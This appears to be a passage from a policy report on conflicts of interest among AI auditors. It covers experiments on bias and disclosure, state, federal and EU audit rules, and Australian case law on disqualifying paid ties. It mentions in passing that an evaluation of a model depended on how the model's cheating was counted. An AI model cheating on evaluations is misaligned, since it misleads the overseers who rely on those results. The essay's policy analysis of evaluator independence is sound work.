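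It is surprising that the two groups differed at all, because the clients were imaginary and the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title on their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. But the two groups did not differ significantly when the auditors worked out their own figures for the accounts.

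The researchers then ran two experiments with 112 people each, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers. In each group of four, one person played the buyer of a company, one played the seller, and the other two played their agents. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the experimenters their own valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

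The agents had every reason to be accurate, so they presumably believed their figures. They had some idea that their role had affected them, but they badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The form of payment made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some agents received a flat $9, some received more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for a reward afterwards at their client's discretion. In the other experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million.

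These results weaken the case for a rule based only on money, because they suggest that working for one side can be enough to bias a person. But each experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of payment. The agents also began as advocates, which auditors are not supposed to be.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this gradual process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far it has gone. It could easily affect AI evaluations. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Someone who had come to share the developer's outlook could choose the more convenient method in good faith.

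### What disclosure does to advice

If evaluators cannot correct for their own bias, perhaps readers who know about the payment can. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Disclosure costs little and nobody has to leave their job. But it works only if readers know roughly how much to discount what they are told, and if evaluators do not respond to the disclosure by giving worse advice.

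Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and gave each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this.

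The jars contained $18.16 on average. Cain reports that advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when they had no conflict, $20.16 when they had a hidden conflict, and $24.16 when their conflict was disclosed. The students tended to underestimate the coins, so the advisers' private estimates are a fairer baseline for these suggestions. Advisers exaggerated by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when the estimators knew about it.

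Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) followed this up in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* by testing two possible explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call "moral licensing". An evaluator who has declared a payment from a developer could similarly feel that the declaration fulfils their duty to the reader.

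Disclosure's effect on advisers has replicated better than its effect on the people they advise. According to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, Sunita Sah successfully replicated the 2011 study in 2019, but found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients less accurate or led them to discount the advice more. So disclosure may not have harmed recipients, but it does not seem to have made them more wary either.

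In other experiments, disclosure has improved advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can lower bias when people think the setting calls for putting clients first and raise it when they think it calls for putting themselves first, because it draws attention to whichever norm applies. This is encouraging for professions with a strong sense of duty, but an auditor who put the client first would still do little for the public if they saw the developer paying the bill as the client.

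Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more favourable experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when participants can see, more clearly than they would in real life, that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosure would not help much when the adviser's bias is sincere. Their objection also partly applies to the coin experiment, whose advisers were students with a plain incentive to mislead and no professional reputation to protect.

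Disclosure may also work less well if the reader depends on the adviser. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosure can make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. Government officials have less reason than patients to feel this pressure, but officials in an office with no technical staff might still find it hard to reject the only report they have.

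Disclosure should still be compulsory. If readers had known of OpenAI's part in FrontierMath, they could have treated the o3 score more cautiously, even without knowing how wrong it might be. Disclosure also tells a regulator which people may need to step aside. But it is too weak to be the only protection when a developer's employee evaluates the developer.

### The missing evidence on AI evaluators

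No direct evidence yet shows whether payment makes AI evaluators more lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgments among the subjects that still need research. The paper concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to assess AI systems.

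*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. It describes auditors as lenient when the audited company selects them, because they want the company to select them again. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical evaluations of AI models. But its ratings of auditors summarise earlier research, and it states that its case studies do not measure the regimes' effectiveness or establish causes. The paper gives a reason to expect leniency among AI auditors, but it does not show how much there is.

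METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected its work. This is perhaps the closest thing to direct evidence, but it is one organisation's account of itself, and it concerns access rather than pay.

Researchers could properly test whether evaluators' conclusions depend on who hires them without much difficulty. They could give experienced evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour, tell half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare their conclusions. Until someone does this, rule-makers have to reason by analogy with accountants and pollution inspectors. Like AI evaluators, these professionals judge clients who control much of the information, but they can usually rely on more settled standards.

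### The case for and against a bar

The main argument for a bar is that recusal and disclosure depend on someone noticing bias that is very hard to notice. Evaluators may be unaware of their own bias, and a reader who sees only the final report cannot tell which tests a more sceptical person would have run. A bar applies before the work starts and, like section 44(iv), requires no proof of motive. Barring engineers from evaluating their employer's model also does not accuse them of dishonesty.

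A bar would also protect evaluators from pressure. An employee who finds a serious fault in the employer's model has to choose between reporting it fully and staying on good terms with the people who decide promotions. Some would report it fully anyway, but independent evaluation should not depend on employees being willing to take that risk.

But a bar also excludes people who would have done the job well. In the experiment with the five accounting problems, auditors working for the company approved about eight more sets of accounts in every hundred than those working for an investor. The experiment can't show whether those extra approvals were mistakes, because the problems had no clear answers. Even if all eight were, replacing these auditors would make matters worse if the replacements knew less and wrongly approved more than eight extra sets per hundred. Experienced AI evaluators are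 scarce, so a bar on them could easily have this effect.

Eight in a hundred is probably too low for real employees, however. The figure came from a line in a questionnaire about an imaginary client, whereas an employee's income and career depend on the company. The calculation also depends on the person's tie to the developer. An engineer on the payroll has a great deal at stake, and can still answer the evaluators' questions without joining the evaluation team. If the evaluators excluded someone who did two days of consulting for the developer four years ago, and so has very little at stake, they could lose an expert for almost no gain in independence.

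People can also get around a bar. Cain found that compulsory disclosure can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. A bar on salaries would give developers and evaluators a much stronger reason to do the same, for instance by replacing a salary with a consulting contract or a research grant. If the rule-maker widens the bar to prevent this, it will also catch more harmless ties.

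A bar can also give false comfort. It would not exclude an unpaid evaluator who shares the developer's opinions or fears losing access to its models. If regulators treated everyone who passed the test as impartial, they might check the work less carefully than they should. In Gujarat, the plants' auditors already needed certification, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for false reports. Although these rules looked strict, they achieved very little because hardly anyone checked the readings.

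### What recusal can handle

Recusal gives up less expertise than a general disqualification from the profession. It works well when only one person has the conflict and the organisation is large enough for someone else to take over.

Recusal does not work when the whole organisation has the conflict. If a firm earns half its income from one developer, every member of staff has some interest in keeping that customer, so nobody without a conflict can take over when one person steps aside. Very small teams have a similar problem.

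The people who decide whether someone should step aside may have interests of their own. In American research funding, officials at a scientist's own institution review the financial conflicts the scientist discloses. Bruton and Sacco, in *What's It To Me?*, modelled this arrangement in an experiment and found that the reviewers' own interests, or those of their institutions, tended to influence their assessments. Similarly, a manager at an evaluation company who is short of staff and facing a deadline could conclude that a colleague's shares in the developer are not a problem.

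One remedy is to make recusal automatic, as Apollo Research does for financial interests, so that no manager has to decide whether an interest is serious enough. But automatic recusal is very similar to the bar discussed here, which would keep people from evaluating a particular developer but not its competitors. The main difference is that breaking a bar could put the whole evaluation in doubt.

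### The proposal to rely on disclosure and recusal

Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts. People would not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family held shares in it directly. They consider political and ideological conflicts a harder problem because these are more difficult to identify and contain.

This ordering has some merit, because a bar on paid ties would leave other ties between evaluators and developers in place. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers, and they cite concerns that the two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter.

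But the proposal is much stricter than "disclosure and recusal" suggests. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick a more agreeable one. IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and a licensing body would review their work and could withdraw their status. Disclosure and recusal would only have to deal with the conflicts that these rules did not prevent.

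Kalkar and colleagues point out that many of the necessary institutions do not exist yet, which weakens the case for relying on disclosure and recusal now. The Gujarat experiment supports the fund and the reviews, but it does not show how well disclosure and recusal would work while developers still choose their own evaluators. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and the fund may not be ready by then.

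The recusal rule also leaves a gap because it names shares but not jobs, which are usually the strongest tie to a developer. Read literally, it would exclude an evaluator whose husband owned a few shares in the developer but admit one of the developer's own engineers, on unpaid leave, who owned none. Kalkar and colleagues presumably did not intend this, since they want evaluators to be financially independent, but a rule should exclude employees explicitly. They also argue that institutions should treat bias as "a foreseeable condition to manage" and not rely on credentials or organisational separation. For people who work at the developer or have been promised a job there, the most reliable way to manage bias is to appoint someone else.

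The same reasoning does not apply to every payment. Automatic recusal can deal with an individual's shares in the developer if the organisation has other qualified staff. Disclosure is probably enough for a small consulting job that ended years ago. Barring everyone who receives an audit fee would leave only volunteers, donor-funded groups and government institutes to do audits. For these fees, the Gujarat experiment suggests changing who chooses and pays the auditor instead.

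## What present audit rules already forbid

Illinois, California, New York City and the European Union restrict who may audit certain AI systems or technology companies, and a bill before the US Congress would add federal restrictions. These rules disqualify auditors who have certain ties, and require other ties only to be disclosed in a report.

A case like Phil Cleary's shows how the rules differ. Suppose an engineer on unpaid leave from a developer joins an outside audit firm and helps to audit that developer, but owns no shares in it and doesn't lead the audit. The reasoning in *Sykes v Cleary* would bar the engineer from taking part. None of the new American laws mentions leave, and only California's AB 1405 would probably exclude the engineer. New York City's older rule on hiring software would exclude the engineer much more clearly.

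The main reason is that most of the rules restrict ties between the developer and the audit firm, but the engineer's job ties the developer to one member of the firm's staff.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already put safety and transparency duties on large developers, but Illinois went further by making them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The other two states only ask developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

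Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each of them must hire a third party to check whether it has met the Act's requirements, which include following the company's published safety framework. The main restriction on ties is a single sentence that bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The quoted wording is from the engrossed text, which predates final passage, but Latham & Watkins describes the same terms in the signed Act.

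The restriction usefully covers ownership in both directions. An audit firm that owned shares in the developer could lose money by writing a damaging report. A developer that owned shares in the audit firm could use its ownership to pressure the firm, even if nobody there had a stake in the developer.

The engrossed text does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear what else counts as one. Shares surely count, and a loan probably does. Consulting contracts are harder to classify. A firm that earns half its income by advising a developer has a financial interest, in the ordinary sense, in keeping that developer happy. But the Act lets a developer pay the auditor "for its services", and the developer could argue that this covers advice as well as audits. If that argument succeeded, a firm could help to write a safety framework and then audit the developer's compliance with it.

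The Act treats individuals more leniently. The audit report must list the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Because lawmakers required disclosure of individual staff conflicts, they probably did not mean every conflict to exclude someone. On this reading, the engineer on leave could work on the audit as long as the report disclosed the connection.

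The opposite reading has some support. The Act calls for an "independent audit", and an audit does not seem independent if one of the developer's own employees helps carry it out. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In company accounting, such standards would not let people audit their own employer. But AI auditing has no settled standards of this kind yet, and a developer accused of breaking the law would reply that the lawmakers knew how to ban ties between auditors and developers but did not ban this one.

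The answer might also change if the engineer worked alone. Nothing in the text stops a developer from hiring an individual as its auditor, and the salary the engineer would return to after the leave could then count as the auditor's financial interest in the developer. It would be strange to exclude the engineer as a sole auditor but accept the same person on a team.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

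Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee the same day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO. Both checks are necessary because a company can follow a weak framework, so the IVO would judge whether the framework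 and the company's other precautions were adequate. It would report at least every six months.

The bill's conflict rules for the yearly audit closely resemble those in Illinois. The developer could not hire an auditor if either had a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the bill also leaves undefined. It could pay the auditor, but not on terms that depended on the findings. The audit report would disclose the conflicts of individual staff. The engineer on leave could probably take part, for the same reasons as in Illinois.

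The language on IVOs is stricter. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could license an applicant only after finding that it had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". If a later change compromised that independence, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and check the independence of their staff and leaders. The person in charge of each assessment would certify that the IVO was "free from conflicts of interest, as defined by regulations issued under this Act".

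Requiring independence from the whole industry is broader than requiring independence from one developer. It could exclude someone employed by a rival, who has no obvious reason to be lenient. It is also difficult to apply literally, because very large developers would have to retain IVOs and would presumably pay them. A successful IVO might therefore earn most of its income from the industry it must be independent of. The drafters probably meant freedom from ownership, control and heavy financial dependence, but they left the Under Secretary to decide what independence means.

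A bar modelled on section 44(iv) could enter federal law through these regulations. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write them, and could define a conflict to include anyone still employed by a developer, with or without pay. But the bill would also let the Under Secretary decide that disclosure and recusal were enough for individuals, so the engineer's eligibility would be uncertain until the regulations were written.

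The bill would let an IVO give part of an assessment to a specialist subcontractor, such as an individual or small firm, but the subcontractor would have to meet the same conflict rules. An IVO therefore could not get around a ban on developers' employees by hiring one through a separate company.

The conflict rules would also matter more than usual because the bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam suggested that fear of lawsuits was one reason consulting fees did not make accountants more lenient. IVOs would have much less to fear from the courts, although they could still lose their licences. The bill would at least require the head of the Government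 Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on how independent IVOs were.

If it passed, the bill would also displace some state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, lists the Illinois Act as a target of a clause barring states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party auditing. Conflict-of-interest rules would change little, since the federal restriction on the yearly audit is so similar to the Illinois one. California's AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors, not developers, though that is far from certain.

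Anthropic has been circulating a different bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web reported that it would not require evaluators to have a licence. A conflict rule can exist without licensing, as in Illinois, but then no official has to examine the evaluator's finances and staff before the work begins. A prohibited tie may therefore be discovered only after the report is finished, if at all.

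### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and sets rules for their conduct, while SB 813 creates a process for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified at the hearings on both laws, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the two "work in tandem".

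From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not count, because METR was measuring what the model could do, not checking compliance with California law.

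Within that limited area, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) has the most detailed conflict rules of the new American laws. An auditor may not audit a company if any financial, business, employment or other tie between them could reasonably be expected to compromise the auditor's independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls could not audit those controls. The Illinois text leaves this problem unresolved.

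People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company until they have finished. A firm may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company in which they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or materially participated in it.

The engineer on leave would probably fall under the general ban, which expressly mentions employment. A developer could object that the law defines an auditor as the person or firm assessing the system, and that the audit firm itself has no employment relationship with the developer. But a firm that knowingly puts the developer's employee on the audit team would struggle to show that its independence was unimpaired.

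The more specific rules are less reliable here. An engineer who worked on the developer's safety controls until last month could not join the audit, but one who worked on an unrelated product might be able to, at least under the 12-month rule. That distinction makes some sense for former employees, because part of the concern is that they would be judging their own work or their old team's. It makes much less sense for current employees, who all depend on the developer for their next salary. The rule against seeking a job is similarly weak, because people with a guaranteed right to return do not need to seek or negotiate for one.

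The general ban also depends on whether a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair independence, whereas the High Court in *Sykes v Cleary* only had to decide whether Cleary held a certain kind of post. California's test can excuse a trivial connection, but it makes it easier for an audit firm under pressure to persuade itself that a connection is trivial. Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules if they comply with their own profession's independence standards.

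SB 813 leaves more to officials, requiring the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for deciding which auditors qualify as IVOs. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts and keeps its financial ties from affecting its conclusions. An IVO may charge the assessed company a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It should also have "no operational or management dependence" on the company. These conditions apply to organisations, so they would not clearly exclude the engineer unless the agency added a rule about staff.

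The phrase "operational dependence" could be read broadly, and the agency will have to decide whether it covers an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees from developers but relies on them for free tokens and early access. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers' employees will help shape the standards for those who assess developers. Their technical knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but perhaps a weaker one when the standards concern conflicts of interest.

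*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments, but the law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A strict conflict rule could therefore lead a developer that disliked the approved evaluators to go without one. Illinois does not have this problem, because its developers must hire an auditor.

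Virginia has not yet written any conflict rules. In 2026 its legislature passed HB 797, which directs a state commission to study how to license IVOs and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Rules in the European Union and New York City

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test these models. They can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

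"Independent" and "external" would ordinarily exclude the developer's own staff, including employees on unpaid leave, who are still staff. But under the exception for failed searches, the more people a strict reading of "independent" excludes, the more easily a company can say that it could not find anyone. A mandatory bar would need to address this, for example by requiring the company to wait for an eligible evaluator or to accept one chosen by a public body.

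The EU applies a broader rule to the scientific panel that helps enforce the AI Act. The regulation that established the panel, reproduced by Springlex (2025), calls for experts who are "independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". They must also publicly declare their interests, and the EU's AI Office can dismiss experts who do not meet their obligations. The engineer on leave would almost certainly be ineligible, even to advise on a competitor's model. Such a broad rule is more practical for a panel with a limited number of seats than for an audit industry that needs hundreds of specialists.

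Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers a different group of companies: very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit organisation must have no conflict of interest with the company or any legal person connected to it. It must not have sold them related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to do so in the 12 months after. Its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules have applied since 2023.

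Article 37 is much clearer than the Illinois Act about consulting, and its reference to connected companies makes it harder for a platform to pay the auditor through a subsidiary. It does not specifically mention audit staff who are on leave from the platform. But its general ban on conflicts of interest would probably exclude the engineer, because an organisation that put the platform's employee on the audit team could hardly claim to have no conflict.

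New York City has the most useful wording on employment. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined "independent auditor" in its rules, which it began to enforce in July 2023.

An auditor does not meet the definition if it has an employment relationship with the employer using the software, or with the vendor that developed or distributes it, "at any point during the bias audit". A direct or material indirect financial interest in either company also disqualifies the auditor. So does having been involved in using, developing or distributing the software, however long ago.

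Unpaid leave suspends the engineer's salary but does not end the employment, so the engineer would fail the test without anyone having to decide whether the leave had affected their judgment. The definition describes an auditor as "a person or group", so it is natural to look at the group's members, although an audit firm might argue that the firm itself is the auditor and the engineer is only one of its workers.

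Like section 44(iv), the New York employment rule stops applying once the person resigns. An engineer who had never worked on the software could leave the vendor on Friday and start auditing the software on Monday, even with a promise of the old job back. The rule covers hiring software, whose auditors mostly compare selection rates between groups of candidates. That work requires less specialised knowledge than testing an advanced model for dangerous behaviour, so a strict rule probably excludes fewer irreplaceable people.

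### Voluntary standards and the proposal from Brundage and colleagues

Evaluators have also started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends a standard called AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. By their account, AEF-1 forbids pay that depends on the results and requires that evaluators be free to choose their methods. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

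AEF-1's requirement to disclose financial dependence implies that some dependent evaluators will keep working. This is realistic for a new profession with few customers, but it means AEF-1 relies partly on readers to discount a conflicted report, and the experiments on disclosure give little reason to expect that they will. AEF-1 also has no legal force, so it only helps if developers and evaluators put it into their contracts.

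Brundage and colleagues go further in their January 2026 proposal. In the main text, they say that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. A footnote relaxes this by barring only the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the audited company. Other team members could hold them if they disclosed them.

The exception exists because many experts on advanced AI own shares in developers, and excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the work. Former employees may also be unable to sell their shares quickly, because many developers are still private companies. An auditor might also own a small piece of a developer indirectly, through an index fund in a pension. Under the proposal, lead auditors would disclose such indirect conflicts, but exactly how to treat them is left for later work.

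Applying a conflict rule only to the lead auditor resembles the argument of Cleary's lawyers that only senior posts should count. It is more defensible here because it depends on the person's role in the audit, not their rank at the developer. Lead auditors coordinate the work and take responsibility for the conclusions, so their conflicts can affect the whole report. But they also have to trust specialists, and a specialist's shares in the developer could matter more than the lead auditor's if nobody else on the team can check the specialist's work.

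The proposal treats recent employees similarly. It favours waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but if a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor might then act as a "front" for a subcontractor who did all the real work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Signing would make the lead auditor more careful, but it would not help much if only the subcontractor could judge the evidence.

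This concession covers people who have left the developer, but the engineer on leave is still an employee. Under the proposal, even a company's internal audit department is not independent enough to provide credible assurance. The proposal does not mention leave, but it probably excludes the engineer, since it would be odd to accept an ordinary employee on leave while rejecting internal auditors, whose job is to check the company. It also recommends public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, limits on how much an audit firm can rely on any one client, and research into alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor.

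### Whether each rule would exclude an employee on unpaid leave

The table applies each rule to the engineer described at the start. "Probably" means that a general ban seems to cover the engineer, although the rule does not expressly mention leave. The ban on a "financial interest" in Illinois and the federal bill is a poor model for reaching the same result as *Sykes v Cleary*, and New York City's reference to an "employment relationship" is a better one.

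| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it exclude the engineer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 44(iv) of the Australian Constitution, for comparison | In force for members of Parliament | Yes, by analogy | Leave does not end the post |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Probably not | Bans financial interests between developer and auditor; staff conflicts only go in the report |
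| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill in committee | Probably not | Nearly the same wording as Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill in committee | Depends on future regulations | Requires independence from the AI industry, but leaves conflicts for officials to define |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | Probably | Bans employment relationships likely to impair independence |
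| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | Depends on future criteria | Concerns the organisation's independence and management of conflicts |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, in effect | Probably | Evaluators must be independent and external |
| EU scientific panel rules | In force | Almost certainly | Experts must be independent of every AI provider |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force for very large platforms and search engines | Probably | Bans any conflict of interest with the audited company |
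| New York City rules under Local Law 144 | In force for hiring software | Yes | Bans an employment relationship at any point during the audit |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Unclear | Requires independence, but also provides for disclosure of conflicts |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Not law | Probably | Requires independent third parties; the concession on staff covers only former employees |

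## Defining the paid tie that disqualifies

New York City's reference to an "employment relationship" covers the engineer on leave, but leaves open how to treat consultants, gifts of computing time and employees of a developer's investors. The Australian rule had a similar gap after *Sykes v Cleary*. Phil Cleary plainly worked for the State of Victoria, so the court had little reason to explain how close a post must be to government to count as "under the Crown". It had to explain this later, when a mayor was about to enter the Senate.

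### Why a mayor could become a senator

The High Court of Australia's *Re Lambie* (2018) arose because Jacqui Lambie, a senator for Tasmania, had lost her seat under the separate rule on foreign citizenship. Officials recounted the ballots without her, and the seat went to Steven Martin, the mayor of Devonport. His council had to pay him more than $20,000 a year as a councillor, plus more than $50,000 as mayor. Everyone agreed that these were offices of profit, but disputed whether he held them under the executive government of Tasmania.

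Katrina McCulloch, who challenged Martin's eligibility, argued that an office was under the Crown if it was subordinate to the government in some way. The federal Attorney-General argued that the office had to depend on the government's will. Six of the seven judges largely agreed with the Attorney-General and held that an office can depend on the government's will in two ways.

The first is appointment. A post is under the Crown if the executive chose the person for it, even if the executive can never remove that person. The judges reasoned that a comfortable job offered as an inducement is "no less attractive because it is secure".

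The second is effective control. Even if somebody else chose the person, the post is under the Crown when the executive effectively controls whether the person keeps it or profits from it. Power over how the person does the job matters only if it helps the executive remove them or stop their pay.

The voters of Devonport had chosen Martin, so his case depended on effective control. McCulloch could rely on several government powers. A conduct panel could suspend a councillor without pay for up to three months, and after a third suspension the minister could remove the councillor. The minister could also suspend councillors for up to six months for ignoring a direction to comply with the law, and could recommend their dismissal after an inquiry.

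The judges held that all this fell short of control, so Martin could take his seat. Apart from a temporary suspension during an inquiry, the government could use these powers only after a formal process had found misconduct or neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania could review the decision. The government set mayors' allowances by regulation, but either house of the state parliament could reject the regulation. Cutting an allowance to punish a mayor for a vote in the Senate would have been unlawful.

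A developer's power over its staff has few of these limits. A company can usually decide for itself whom to promote, whose contract to renew and whose bonus to cut, without first holding a public inquiry. Nearly every post at a developer would therefore be "under" the developer by either route. The effective control test is more useful for people who hold no post there but have something the company can take away.

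### A money interest or a clash of duties

*Sykes v Cleary* relied heavily on the idea that a public servant's duties were incompatible with those of a member of Parliament. *Re Lambie* largely abandoned this idea. The six judges wrote that section 44(iv) targets a conflict between a member's duty and a financial interest that the executive could exploit, and that any prevention of clashes between two sets of duties is a lucky side effect. They argued that a rule against clashing duties would not have been limited to offices of profit, since unpaid posts also carry duties, and would not have exempted state ministers, whose duties clash with a federal member's more than a teacher's do.

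Twomey replies that a rule aimed only at executive influence would not cover state posts like Cleary's. She also finds no support for the narrow view in the section's history.

Twomey's account of where the section came from seems the better one. But someone drafting a new rule can choose its purpose, and the narrower purpose is easier to apply. Samuel Griffith, one of the drafters of the Constitution, told a convention in 1891 that the aim was to keep out people "dependent for their livelihood upon the government". With "developer" in place of "government", this describes the purpose of a bar on paid ties well. A drafter with that purpose would look for money that the developer can give or withhold, and leave shared opinions and overwork to other rules.

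Justice Edelman agreed that Martin was eligible but rejected the majority's test. He thought the phrase had a settled meaning by 1901 that covered people the Crown appointed or employed, and that the Crown had neither appointed nor employed Martin.

The majority said that Cleary's post was under the Crown because the executive had appointed him. But Edelman pointed out that a Teachers Tribunal had appointed him in 1975, and that teachers elected three of its six members. The government also could not dismiss him at will. On this view, Cleary's disqualification makes more sense if government employment alone was enough to disqualify him.

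A rule for evaluators should adopt Edelman's point about employment even if it keeps the effective control test. Otherwise a developer could hire through a staffing agency or an independent committee and argue that it had not appointed anyone. It would be strange if an engineer's eligibility to audit depended on who sat on the interview panel years earlier.

### Office: why consultants need their own words

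An office is a position with duties attached, and it usually outlasts the person who holds it. Twomey explains that a lawyer the government hires for a case does not hold an office, even though the government pays the fee. Other parts of the Constitution may cover the lawyer, because they deal separately with people who contract with the public service or take fees for services to the Commonwealth.

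A rule for AI evaluators has to cover paid work as well as paid posts. If it borrowed only the word "office", it would miss consultants, and a developer could easily get around it by ending an engineer's employment and hiring the same engineer by the day.

### Profit: declined pay, expenses and gifts in kind

The test in the Australian and British cases is whether pay attaches to the post, even if the holder never receives it. John George, for example, became a director of a slate company in Scotland because a minister had nominated him as a condition of a government loan. While the company owed the government money, it could pay its directors only if the minister agreed, and George received nothing. In 1955 a House of Commons committee still found that he held an office of profit, because the minister might have agreed to payment.

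Charles Beattie's letters of appointment to several tribunals described the work as voluntary and unpaid. He too was disqualified, because the legislation allowed payment for time he might otherwise have spent earning. The committee gave more weight to the legislation than to the letters because the government could later decide to pay him.

These decisions seem harsh to the individuals, but they prevent a developer from describing someone as an unpaid adviser until the evaluation is over and then starting to pay the usual fee. If the developer's other advisers receive a fee, the evaluator's decision to go without one should not matter.

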